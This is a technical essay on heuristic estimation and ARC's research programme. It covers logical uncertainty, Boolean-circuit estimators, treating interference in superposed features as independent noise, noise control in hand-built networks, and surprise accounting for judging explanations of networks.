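A Bayesian starts with a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence, and updates it as evidence comes in. This works badly for mathematics, because the ordinary rules of probability give probability 1 to everything that follows from the axioms, so an ideal Bayesian would already be certain of every digit of √101. Researchers who study "logical uncertainty" have therefore looked for ways to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not yet settled. One such system, the logical inductor, weights prediction methods by how well they have done so far.

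*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a running example to show how a heuristic estimator should behave. The quantity to estimate is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. With no further information, each of the twenty digits is estimated at 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are proved, the estimate is 78, the correct sum.

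Each proof changes the estimate only for the digit it concerns, whereas a reasoner who learns from experience would also revise other estimates. Christiano, Neyman and Xu imagine a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms in which a thousand randomly chosen terms all turn out to equal 7. A person would infer that the rest are probably 7 too. They call this inductive reasoning and want a "deductive" estimator instead, which would correct its estimates for those thousand terms and leave the others unchanged.

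This is plainly a worse way to get the right answer. They want it because a deductive argument would have to identify what makes the terms equal 7, whereas a thousand sevens are only evidence that something does. For the same reason, they set aside random sampling, which technically fits their definition of a heuristic estimator. They could not formally define the difference between inductive and deductive estimators. A deductive estimator also does not replace a Bayesian's overall judgement, because its output depends entirely on the arguments someone has supplied. Even its estimate for 2 × 2 need not be 4 until someone supplies an argument that includes the multiplication.

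### Results for Boolean circuits

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, studies the problem of estimating the share of inputs on which a Boolean circuit outputs 1. Many of his examples are lists of clauses. Each clause specifies a value for each of three input bits and holds if at least one bit has its specified value. The circuit outputs 1 if every clause holds. A clause with three different input bits fails on one in eight inputs, so the default estimate for k clauses is (7/8)ᵏ.

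This is also the exact average over all the ways of choosing the required values. Neyman improves on it one input at a time. For each input, he keeps its required values as they are in the actual circuit, averages over the rest, and calculates how much the result differs from (7/8)ᵏ. He then adds up these differences as if they were independent pieces of evidence. On 10,000 random circuits with ten inputs and five clauses, the estimates explained 78% of the variance in the true values. However, the method can return a number below 0 or above 1.

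Neyman then asks whether an efficient algorithm can both be linear and respect proofs. For circuits, linearity means that the estimate for a circuit is the average of the estimates for the same circuit with some input fixed at 0 and at 1. An algorithm respects proofs if, given a proof of a linear inequality between the output shares of several circuits, its estimates satisfy that inequality.

He gives a polynomial-time algorithm with both properties. It collects all the inequalities that the supplied proofs establish, adds the relations that must hold between versions of the same circuit, and finds a set of numbers that satisfies all these constraints.

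Usually many sets of estimates are permitted, and the algorithm chooses among them arbitrarily. Choosing the centre of the permitted region would make the estimates depend on irrelevant facts, though it seems more principled. Neyman starts with three circuits about which nothing is known, so each gets an estimate of 1/2. He then adds a fourth, which outputs 1 when the other three all do, and the inequalities that any such circuit must satisfy. These inequalities hold whatever the first three circuits are, yet adding them moves the estimate for each of the three to 14/25.

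Requiring every estimate to lie between 0 and 1 creates a more serious limit. Neyman proves that no efficient algorithm can then have all three properties, unless counting the solutions of a logical formula is easy, which computer scientists very much doubt. The proof again uses lists of clauses, this time treating the required values as additional inputs. Suppose we give the estimator short proofs that the average output is (7/8)ᵏ overall and 0 over all inputs that violate a particular clause in a particular way. Since no estimate can be negative, an average of 0 forces the estimate for each of those inputs to be 0. The remaining estimates can't exceed 1, so they must all equal 1 to reach the overall average. The estimator therefore gives the right answer for every input. By linearity, it also gives the exact number of solutions for any choice of required values, which is the hard counting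 problem.

So an efficient estimator that is linear and respects proofs must sometimes return a probability below 0 or above 1. A proof that the true value lies between 0 and 1 can correct one such estimate, but not the others. Fixing every input of a circuit with n inputs can produce 2ⁿ different versions, too many to correct individually.

### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues start from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Bayesians already satisfy a version of this. Someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise their estimate should raise it today, so their current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later.

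For heuristic estimators the corresponding property is iterated estimation. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

In the example with the digits, suppose the estimator has only the proof about √101, so its estimate of the sum is 90.5. Its estimate of the number it would return if it also had the proof about √102 should again be 90.5.

A second property, error orthogonality, requires the error in estimating Y from Π to have an estimated correlation of zero with the estimate of any other quantity X from part of Π. If the two were correlated, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y, and a good estimate should already include that correction.

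Both properties are plausible, but they offer little help in finding an estimator. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by having the algorithm recognise questions about its own output and treat them as a special case. The simplest equations that follow from either property also contain the estimator's own code, so they don't determine what it should return for any simple quantity. Whether the two properties rule out anything that linearity and respect for proofs allow was left open.

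The paper therefore considers a version that can be checked from outside. It uses a distribution of similar problems and a predictor X that is easy to compute for each one. An estimator f is X-accurate if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X over the distribution is zero, where Y is the true value and f(Y) is the estimate. This means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not reduce its average squared error. For example, suppose the problems are to compute 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, so it isn't c₁-accurate.

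The approach ran into problems in two test cases. The first was the expected product of several correlated normal variables. The researchers proved that computing an accurate estimator of linear form for it is at least as hard as the counting problem in Neyman's theorem. They could efficiently compute approximately accurate estimates, but only under certain assumptions about the predictors. The second was the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries that is very hard to compute. An accurate estimator built from three simple predictors sometimes gave a negative answer for matrices with only positive entries. A natural alternative avoided the negative answers but was not accurate. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed, and left open how to make the idea of unpredictable errors precise.

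### Selected arguments

A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and we want their sum. The default estimate is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, which is closer to 0. This is bad luck, and it will sometimes happen however people look for arguments. It becomes a serious objection when someone chooses the arguments for their effect on the estimate.

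In the running example with 10,000 features, an inactive feature receives some average interference over all inputs. Its overlaps with other features are as likely to be positive as negative, so the default estimate of this average is 0, and the true value will typically be within a few thousandths of that. If someone computes the feature's overlaps with the other 9,999 and reports only the positive ones, every report is correct and relevant, but together they raise the estimate to about 0.126, roughly forty times the typical size of the true value. Reporting only the negative overlaps would lower it to about −0.126.

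Letting two sides argue against each other does not solve the problem. Suppose a sum has 3,000 terms, of which 1,000 equal 2 and 2,000 equal −1, and each term is estimated as zero until it is revealed. If each side may reveal 500 terms, one side adds 1,000 to the estimate and the other subtracts 500. The estimate is then 500, although the true sum is zero, because the arguments on one side are individually stronger. Christiano, Neyman and Xu give an infinite version in which the true sum is finite but the estimate grows without limit as the debate continues. They also construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but an arguer can keep moving its estimate from one end of that range to the other forever.

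The six properties prevent only cruder kinds of manipulation. Nobody can move an estimate by repeating an argument, reordering the arguments or adding irrelevant ones, or push it past a proven bound. The positive overlaps are new, true and relevant, so all six properties allow them to count. Christiano, Neyman and Xu left out a seventh property, that every argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth, because they think that even an ideal estimator would lack it. Iterated estimation doesn't prevent someone from choosing arguments selectively either. It requires that the estimator be unable to predict which way the next argument will move the estimate, but the person who chose the argument may know.

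A Bayesian would ask who chose the arguments and why, and would be suspicious if a thousand reported overlaps were all positive. A heuristic estimator receives only the arguments, so it cannot correct for how they were chosen. Christiano, Neyman and Xu accept this limitation and regard the estimates as reasonable when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. Their open problem, however, requires estimates that withstand an opponent's misleading arguments. They hope that selection causes lasting errors only for "poorly behaved" quantities, such as sums whose positive and negative parts are enormous and nearly cancel. They had no definition of such quantities, and they say that if ordinary quantities were also vulnerable, the whole project of formalising heuristic arguments would be in doubt.

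## What follows if interference is treated as independent noise?

In the running example, the presumption of independence lets us calculate in a few lines how often an inactive feature's reading exceeds 0.5. The reading is the sum of the feature's ten overlaps with the active features. These overlaps average zero and have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 0.032.

The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, plus twice the covariance of every pair of terms. Ten overlaps form 45 pairs, and the presumption sets all 45 covariances to zero. That leaves

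variance = 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01, so the standard deviation is √0.01 = 0.1.

The threshold of 0.5 is therefore five standard deviations above the average. A normal distribution gives values that high with a probability of about 2.9 in 10 million. With 9,990 inactive features per input, an auditor should expect about one false reading every 350 inputs.

### What each step presumes

The calculation assumes that the overlaps average zero, that they are uncorrelated, and that their sum follows a bell curve even far from its centre. An error in any of these assumptions matters a great deal at five standard deviations. If the overlaps averaged 0.01, for instance, the threshold would be only four standard deviations away and false readings would be 110 times as common.

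Hardly any of this is in doubt in the running example. We chose the active features at random, so their overlaps with a given inactive feature are almost exactly uncorrelated. We know all the directions, so we can compute the average overlap. The bell curve is accurate even though the sum has only ten terms, because each overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions is very nearly normal. Individual features will typically differ by about a third, because each has its own fixed set of overlaps. The proof for this case gave a ceiling of four in a million, 13 times the estimate, so the presumption isn't a big improvement on proof here.

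The presumption of independence makes a much larger difference when nobody has specified which features occur together. The proof then had to allow for the worst possible grouping, which raised its upper bound to one in seven. The heuristic estimate stays at 3 in 10 million because no one has specified a grouping. The whole difference, a factor of about half a million, comes from presuming that features which are active together have unrelated overlaps with any third feature.

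### A correlation of 0.1

Suppose this presumption is slightly wrong, and any two of the ten active overlaps have a correlation of 0.1. (Correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1.) For k active features in d dimensions and a correlation of ρ between each pair of overlaps,

variance = (k/d) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 0.01 × (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.019.

The standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.138, so the threshold is only 3.6 standard deviations away. The probability of a false reading rises to about 1.4 in 10,000, roughly 500 times higher than before.

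| Correlation between overlaps | Standard deviation | Probability of a false reading | False readings per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.104 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.138 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.192 | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 47 |

The correlation between a random direction's overlaps with two active features equals the overlap of those two features with each other. So a correlation of 0.1 means that features which occur together have directions about 84° apart instead of 90°. Features for courts, contracts and statutes might well be this close. Looking at one pair wouldn't reveal the correlation, because about 40,000 of the 50 million pairs in the running example overlap by more than 0.1 by chance. The damage comes from all 45 pairs of active features having positive overlaps at once.

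The effect also grows with the number of active features. A correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by 1.9 when ten features are active and by 10.9 when 100 are. If training had instead pushed the directions of co-occurring features apart, the correlation would be negative and the default estimate would be too high.

An average correlation near zero does not rule out a high rate of false readings. Suppose the active features are unrelated on 999 inputs in 1,000, but their overlaps have a correlation of 0.3 on the remaining one. The correlation averaged over all inputs is then only 0.0003, yet the rate of false readings is about 17 times the default, and nearly all of them come from that one input in a thousand. For a rare event, an auditor needs to know whether the disturbances are ever correlated, which a covariance of zero doesn't rule out.

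### Growth from layer to layer

For the network that writes all 10,000 readings along new random directions at each layer, the worst cases added up to a possible error of over 60,000 by the third layer.

Independent errors add up differently. If 10,000 errors all have size e, the worst case is that they share a sign and total 10,000e. If their signs are unrelated, the typical total is only 100e, because the squares add and √10,000 is 100. Engineers call this adding in quadrature. In our network, each new reading carries over its old error and collects a small share of every other reading, so

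new variance = 11 × old variance + 0.01.

This gives typical errors of 0.1, 0.35 and 1.15 in the first three layers. These are far smaller than 60,000, but 1.15 is already larger than the reading of a feature that is present. Assuming independence reduces the growth to a factor of about 3.3 per layer, which is still exponential.

Errors grow slowly only if each layer adds a little independent noise without amplifying the noise it receives. In that case, 100 layers that each add an error of 0.01 typically produce a total error of 0.1, compared with 1 in the worst case. So a deep network that computes with superposed features has to remove noise as it goes. Researchers who design such networks by hand have tried several ways to do this.

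### Noise control in hand-built networks

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that compute, for every pair of features, whether both are present, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. In the simplest version, each neuron reads a small random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. To check a particular pair, you average the outputs of the neurons that read both. A third active feature can make some of these neurons fire wrongly, but only a small share of them read it, and that share is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the total number of neurons.

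If such layers are stacked, the errors may grow exponentially, so Hänni and colleagues put an error-correcting layer after each one. A neuron in the correcting layer reads many features, each with a small error, and the designers give each feature a random plus or minus sign. Bernstein's inequality, a theorem about sums of independent random terms, then guarantees that, except with negligible probability, n errors of size e add up to about √n × e, ignoring logarithmic factors. Finally, a staircase-shaped function built from ReLUs rounds each total to the nearest whole number, which removes any error below one third.

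This works until the summed error is too big to round away. For a fixed number of active features, and again ignoring logarithmic factors, that happens when a network with d neurons per layer has more than about d^1.5 features. The theorem is about very wide networks, and constants matter at moderate sizes. With the running example's numbers, each neuron would read about 100 features with errors of about 0.1 each, for a typical total error of 1, which is three times what rounding can remove. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 neurons could handle only about 1,100 features, so there would be almost no superposition.

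*Circuits in Superposition*, a post on work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, extends the idea from single logical operations to whole small networks, or circuits. It describes how to pack many circuits into one large network when only a few are active on any input. Each neuron in a circuit gets several copies in the large network, shared with other circuits, and averaging over the copies reduces the effect of any misfires. The post adds up the noise from the active circuits as if it came from independent sources. A reader who repeated the calculation got the same result for one layer but found that the noise grew too much over several. According to a notice added in August 2025, some of the mathematics was wrong, but the errors don't change the main ideas very much.

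The sequel from June 2025, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, explains where the extra noise comes from. An active circuit leaks a little of its signal into inactive circuits that share neurons with it. In the next layer, the inactive circuits' weights still process the leaked signal, and some of it flows back into the active circuits. The largest errors therefore first appear in the second layer, so an experiment with only one layer of computation would miss them.

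Suppose T circuits, each with c neurons per layer, share a network with d neurons per layer. Without any noise removal, the error grows by a factor of about √(Tc/d) per layer. This is greater than 1 whenever the circuits together have more neurons than the network, which is the whole point of superposition. (Ten thousand features in 1,000 dimensions give √10, or 3.2, close to the factor of 3.3 above.)

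The remedy is to use the flat part of the ReLU. If a neuron serves only inactive circuits, its input is negative enough that a small error can't raise it above zero, so the neuron stays off and passes nothing on. Noise can then travel only through neurons that are serving an active circuit. With k circuits active, the typical error in layer l, from the second layer on, is about

√((l − 1) × k × T × c²/d²).

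With noise removal, the error grows with the square root of depth. For 50,000 circuits of four neurons each in a network 10,000 neurons wide, with two circuits active at a time, the error is about 0.13 in the second layer and 0.38 in the tenth, leaving out constant factors. Without noise removal, it would grow by a factor of 4.5 at every layer.

This protection fails if the leaked signal becomes larger than an inactive circuit can tolerate, because neurons that should be off then switch on and let more noise through. The protection also depends on circuits having different neighbours in each layer, so the designers reshuffle which circuits share neurons. Otherwise, the inactive circuits that received the most noise in one layer would share the most neurons with active circuits in the next, and the errors would be much larger. The designers realised this only when they wrote the code, because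 their formula had treated the noise and the sharing as uncorrelated and nothing in it showed that this was wrong.

*Circuits in Superposition 2* estimates the largest error over all inputs and circuits by treating the errors as independent draws from a normal distribution. The post notes that they are not fully independent, because the arrangement of circuits is fixed and some sources of error recur from input to input, but argues that these shared sources are a tiny part of the total when few circuits are active. The resulting limit on the number of circuits is about d²/(k²c²), again ignoring logarithmic factors.

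The designers also allow any two circuits to share at most one neuron for each neuron in a circuit. This limits how much one circuit can interfere with another, but it also limits the number of copies. *Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up from December 2025, spreads each of the signals marking a circuit as active over six pairs of neurons. In a discussion of the paper, its authors explain that more copies at the size they were using would have broken the sharing rule, and their error calculation would no longer have held.

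*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) describes a network in which noise does not accumulate. The network computes a chosen list of pairwise combinations exactly, so no layer passes error to the next and any number of layers can be stacked. When each input feature affects only a few outputs, the network sends the features to a dedicated channel for each output and combines them there. The channels themselves are in superposition.

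The number of active features limits this design. The basic version assumes that this number is a small constant. Allowing v active features multiplies the network's size by about v × 2^v × log m, where m is the number of input features. For ten active features, v × 2^v alone is more than 10,000. Adler and Shavit's design therefore keeps the error at zero as more features become active, but the network it requires grows rapidly.

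### Where the randomness comes from

When Hänni and colleagues bound the noise in their networks, the randomness is real, because they choose the connections or their signs at random. They prove that nearly every choice works. Their results hold "outside negligible probability", which means that as the number of features grows, the chance of a bad choice shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of that number. The chance stays negligible even when added up over all the features, and a designer who made a bad draw could draw again.

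An untrained network is also a random draw, since training normally starts from random weights. Hänni and colleagues prove that if a single layer of ReLU neurons with random weights is wide enough, the answer for every pair of features can be read from it with a small error. The weights don't have to be designed, because random ones are spread widely enough over the possible combinations.

Training replaces that draw with fixed weights that depend on the data, so the theorem's probability no longer applies. Some randomness remains if the auditor specifies a distribution of inputs, but overlaps that line up on certain inputs will do so every time those inputs occur.

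The theorem assumes that the network's directions were drawn at random, which they were not. Under the presumption of independence, an auditor calculates as if they had been, except for any relations someone has found between them. The auditor gets the same numbers as the theorem would give, but without its guarantee.

People who study the circuits of trained networks already make this presumption implicitly. In ARC's example of the two curve detectors, a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects the early neuron to the later one. An analyst might conclude from these weights that the later neuron detects curves because the early one does, without ruling out an "anti-early curve detector", ARC's term for a neuron that cancels the signal.

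The later neuron's total input is X + Y, where X comes from the early curve detector and Y from everything else. The analyst assumes that Y is, on average, the same whether or not a curve is present, so a curve changes the total only through X. If someone finds a neuron that cancels the detector's effect, the analyst includes it and lowers the estimate. ARC considers this reasonable practice, and it is hard to see how anyone could study large circuits otherwise. The analyst can also check the result independently by showing the network some curves and seeing whether the later neuron responds, but this check is not available for an event that occurs once in ten million inputs.

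### A heuristic estimate for a trained network

During a visit to ARC, Gabriel Wu applied the presumption to a trained network in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024). The network is a small transformer of the kind Gross and colleagues studied in their compact proofs, but it picks the largest of ten numbers instead of four. The ten numbers are all different and lie between 1 and 64. Wu wanted the average probability that the network gives to the correct answer, which he calls soft accuracy. There are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, too many to check individually.

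Wu describes each uncertain quantity by ten values, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth, and so on up to its highest tenth. To combine two quantities, he presumes they are independent, computes the result for all 100 pairs of values, sorts the results, and averages each successive group of ten to get ten values again. Tracking ten values keeps more of a distribution's shape than tracking only its average.

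He begins by fixing the correct answer and the last number in the sequence, which is the one whose position produces the output. The distributions of the attention scores then follow directly from the weights, apart from the rounding into tenths. The presumption comes in when he turns scores into attention weights. The weight on the largest number is

X / (X + Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y₉),

where X depends on the score of the largest number and the Ys on the scores of the other nine. Wu treats all ten as independent and gives the nine Ys the same distribution. In fact they are related, if only because no number can appear twice.

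He then averages over the possible last numbers and estimates the score that the network gives to each of the 64 candidate answers. Each score is a sum of four terms:

- what the attention head copies from the largest number;
- what it copies from the other nine numbers;
- what reaches the output directly from the last number, bypassing the attention head;
- a constant that depends only on the position.

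The first three terms vary with the input, and Wu presumes that they are independent. Within the first two, he also treats the attention weight and the copied information as independent. But the last number affects both the attention weights and the direct route, so presuming independence ignores a link between the terms. He then converts the 64 scores into probabilities as before, presumes independence again, and averages over the possible correct answers.

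Wu lets terms vary and partly cancel, whereas Gross and colleagues had to assume the most damaging values for the same kinds of terms. Wu's calculation takes about three seconds.

The trained network's estimated soft accuracy is 0.99992, and the true value is 0.99990. The best short proof for the max-of-four networks certified an accuracy of 95.3%, while the true accuracy was 99.92%. ARC describes Wu's network as the one from the proofs, but the two results are for different numbers of inputs and different measures of accuracy, so they can't be compared directly.

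A match to within 0.00002 is also less impressive than it looks, because the true value is so close to 1 that guessing the network was perfect would have been off by only 0.0001. An auditor cares about the shortfall from perfection. The estimate of that shortfall is 0.00008 and the true value is 0.00010, so the estimate is about a fifth too low.

In a second, more demanding test, Wu made 100 damaged copies of the network by adding random noise to every weight. He then compared his estimate for each copy with the soft accuracy measured on 10,000 sampled inputs. The estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, and he was "somewhat satisfied" with this. He was not worried about having tuned the method to fit, because it has few adjustable parts and he had not used its performance to decide how to change it.

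The estimates tend to overstate accuracy, which is the worse direction of error for an auditor. The crude description by tenths may be part of the reason, since using more groups consistently lowered the estimate. Relations that Wu assumed did not exist could also contribute, but he did not separate the two causes. His test also did not involve rare failures, for which auditors most need an alternative to sampling. In his test, sampling 10,000 random inputs was already enough to measure each damaged network's accuracy to within about a percentage point.

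## How does surprise accounting decide when noise needs an explanation?

Wu could not say how much of the error in his estimates came from relations he had missed. Every heuristic estimate has some error, so researchers have to judge whether the error is large enough to justify looking for more structure, and whether a proposed structure accounts for it. In 2024 Jacob Hilton of ARC described surprise accounting, a method for making these judgments.

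The method measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. An explanation's score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts how many times the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason, or how many free parameters (adjustable values) it has. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation. A lower total is better, so a new observation is worth adding if it takes more bits off the second term than it adds to the first.

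### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs. Its upper half combines them through seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. The lower half has the same layout and inputs, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely each time, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise. The explanation starts with the fact that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR of two unrelated random values is TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

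The next observation is about the NOT gates, which could appear in 15 places in the upper half, each with a counterpart in the lower half. In the first layer, exactly one place in each pair has a NOT, while in later layers either both do or neither does. This pattern across 15 pairs adds 15 bits of surprise. Finally, each of the seven pairs of remaining gates has an AND in one half and an OR in the other, which adds 7 more bits.

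| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The above and the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The above and the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The NOT gates lower the total by less than a tenth of a bit. They ensure that corresponding connections in the two halves carry opposite values at the start of the circuit, but we don't yet know which kinds of gates are paired. If two corresponding gates are of different kinds, their outputs stay opposite; if they are of the same kind, the correlation averages out to zero. The correlation therefore halves at each of three layers, from −1 to −0.125, and the chance of TRUE rises only from 75% to 78.1%. Over 256 inputs this reduces the surprise by 15.08 bits, but specifying the NOT gates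 adds 15.

Once we know that the gates always differ in type, the correlation stays at −1 throughout. The lower half is then the exact negation of the upper half, so their OR is always TRUE. The last 7 bits of explanation remove 91 bits of surprise, but only because the previous 15 had established a relation for them to preserve.

This makes it hard to search for explanations one observation at a time. The first eight pairs of NOT gates add 8 bits to the total and save none by themselves, because without the later pairs we can't tell whether the two halves tend to agree or disagree. A search that rejected every step that raised the total would stop at the OR gate. ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, which may run into the same difficulty.

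Hilton knows to stop at 23 bits of surprise because he built the circuit. He chose the upper half at random, made the lower half its negation, and joined them with an OR. That fixed 23 binary choices. ARC's general rule is to compare the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

The 23-bit explanation happens to be a proof. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect to do better than treating its output as random.

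### False readings in the running example

The same method can be applied to interference. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from ARC.

Suppose an auditor runs the network with 10,000 features on a million random inputs and reads one randomly chosen inactive feature each time. If the overlaps are independent, the chance of a reading above 0.5 is 2.9 in 10 million, so the auditor should expect 0.29 such false readings. Suppose the auditor finds 140, about as many as a correlation of 0.1 between the active features' overlaps would produce.

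The Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing n rare, independent events when the expected number is λ. It is λⁿe^(−λ)/n!, so for λ = 0.29 and n = 140 the surprise is

log₂(140!) + 140 × log₂(1/0.29) + 0.29 × log₂(e) ≈ 801 + 250 + 0.4 ≈ 1,050 bits.

Now suppose someone points out that features which occur together have overlaps of about 0.1. Writing the correlation to two decimal places means choosing one of 100 values, which takes about 7 bits. Another 13 bits would be enough to pick out this kind of relation from a list of 8,000. With this 20-bit explanation, the expected count becomes about 140. The probability of getting exactly 140 is about 1 in 30, which leaves 5 bits of surprise. The explanation and the remaining surprise total 25 bits, down from 1,050.

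A third decimal place would cost 3.3 bits and save about 3 at most, so two decimals are enough.

The amount of evidence also matters. After only 10,000 inputs, the auditor would probably have seen one or two false readings. Under independence, one false reading has a surprise of 8 bits and two have 18, so a 20-bit explanation would not yet reduce the total surprise.

### When the count matches the prediction

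If the million inputs produce no false readings, the surprise under independence is 0.4 bits. There is nothing to explain.

With a billion inputs, independence predicts about 290 false readings. A count of 290 still carries about 5 bits of surprise, because any exact number is somewhat unlikely. An explanation could remove at most those 5 bits, so adding the 20-bit correlation would increase the total even if it predicted the count perfectly. A count of zero would carry more than 400 bits. The auditor would then have good reason to look for whatever suppresses interference, such as training having pushed apart the directions of features that occur together.

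A count of false readings that matches the prediction doesn't prove that the overlaps are independent. A correlation of 0.1 with an average overlap of −0.019 gives almost the same rate of false readings as no correlation with an average of zero. An auditor who counted only false readings would see nothing to explain, and would badly mispredict the rate on new inputs where the average overlap returned to zero.

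### Comparison with description length

Surprise accounting closely resembles the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978 as a way to choose between statistical models. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the principle's two-part form as L(M) + L(D | M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model M and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data D using the model. ARC also compares the total surprise to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula that penalises each fitted parameter. In bits, the penalty per parameter is half of log₂ n for n observations, or about 10 bits for a million observations.

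The methods differ in what they explain. Minimum description length is a way to find a good model of the data, and the best model of 256 TRUEs is a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That model doesn't explain why this particular network of gates outputs TRUE every time.

The same shortcut exists for interference. One could state that false readings occur 1.4 times in 10,000 instead of naming a correlation. Writing down a rate to within 10% takes perhaps 8 bits, and 5 bits of surprise would remain, for a total of 13. That is fewer than the 25 bits of the real explanation, and the arithmetic alone doesn't rule it out. ARC would exclude it because the rate comes from counting instead of being deduced from the weights, but Christiano, Neyman and Xu found that distinction hard to define formally.

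Other researchers have used description length to judge explanations of networks. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) compares sparse autoencoders that reconstruct the activations to within a fixed error, and prefers the one that takes the fewest bits to communicate. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that interpretability methods should aim explicitly at shorter descriptions. Surprise accounting measures both length and error in bits, so it can determine how much extra length a smaller error is worth, which a fixed error tolerance does not.

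ARC sees the same advantage over proofs, which are compared by length and tightness. The longer proofs about the max-of-four networks gave tighter bounds, but length and tightness have no common unit, so we can't use them to decide which proof is the better explanation. In the circuit example, checking all 256 inputs would leave no surprise, but each check would itself have "worked out" and would count for one bit, so the total would still be 256 bits.

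Hilton's method counts only bits, not computing time, so the arithmetic needed to work out how a correlation fades through the circuit adds nothing to the total.

### What an explanation should cost

Counting the final OR gate as 1 bit assumes that a gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If nine gates in ten were ORs, noticing one would add only 0.15 bits. Hilton also doesn't count the almost 4 bits needed to specify which of the 15 gates he means.

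Kolmogorov complexity measures a string by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Switching to another programming language changes that length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long strings. But if that amount were a few hundred bits, it would be far larger than totals of 23 or 25 bits.

ARC's definition is also ambiguous about how to measure surprise. "How many free parameters" suggests counting the length of a statement, and "how many times did it just work out" suggests counting how unlikely the statement was to be true. The two measures agree in the circuit, because each pair takes 1 bit to specify and had a 1 in 2 chance of matching. They differ greatly in the running example. Stating that features which occur together overlap by 0.1 takes about 20 bits, but the probability that ten random directions in 1,000 dimensions would have an average overlap that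 high is below 1 in 2²⁰⁰. If the 10,000 features form a thousand groups of ten, the coincidences add up to more than 200,000 bits. By the second measure, including the correlation in the explanation would not reduce the total surprise until the auditor had seen roughly 200 million inputs.

Whether the noise needs an explanation therefore depends on how we count the surprise of the explanation itself, and ARC has not settled on a rule for this. I would still take the correlation into account, because it changes the rate of false readings by a factor of 500 whichever rule is used.

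The length of a description also depends on how much computing time is allowed to unpack it. In an overview of the research programme, a researcher at ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, determines all of its weights. This description is extremely short, but using it means repeating the whole training run. The researcher suggests supplying a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last, and acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case.

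Researchers who work with larger networks face the same question. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses the minimum description length principle to derive a way of splitting a network's weights into simple parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) apply a successor of this method to a language model with 67 million parameters. They look for a set of parts where only a few matter on any given input, and test whether the others can be removed in any combination, including those chosen to do the most damage. They agree that interpretability calls for a minimum description length, but ask "of what kind of description?"

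### Accounts of trained networks

ARC has applied surprise accounting to trained networks, but only tiny ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest network that ARC analyses in detail has 10 parameters, takes two numbers as input, and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

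Its decision depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive or negative, where x₀ and x₁ are the two inputs. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of the regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the network is accurate only if the coefficients are almost equal, and they turn out to agree to about one part in 2¹¹. ARC charges for each fact it had to check:

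- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in four regions;
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

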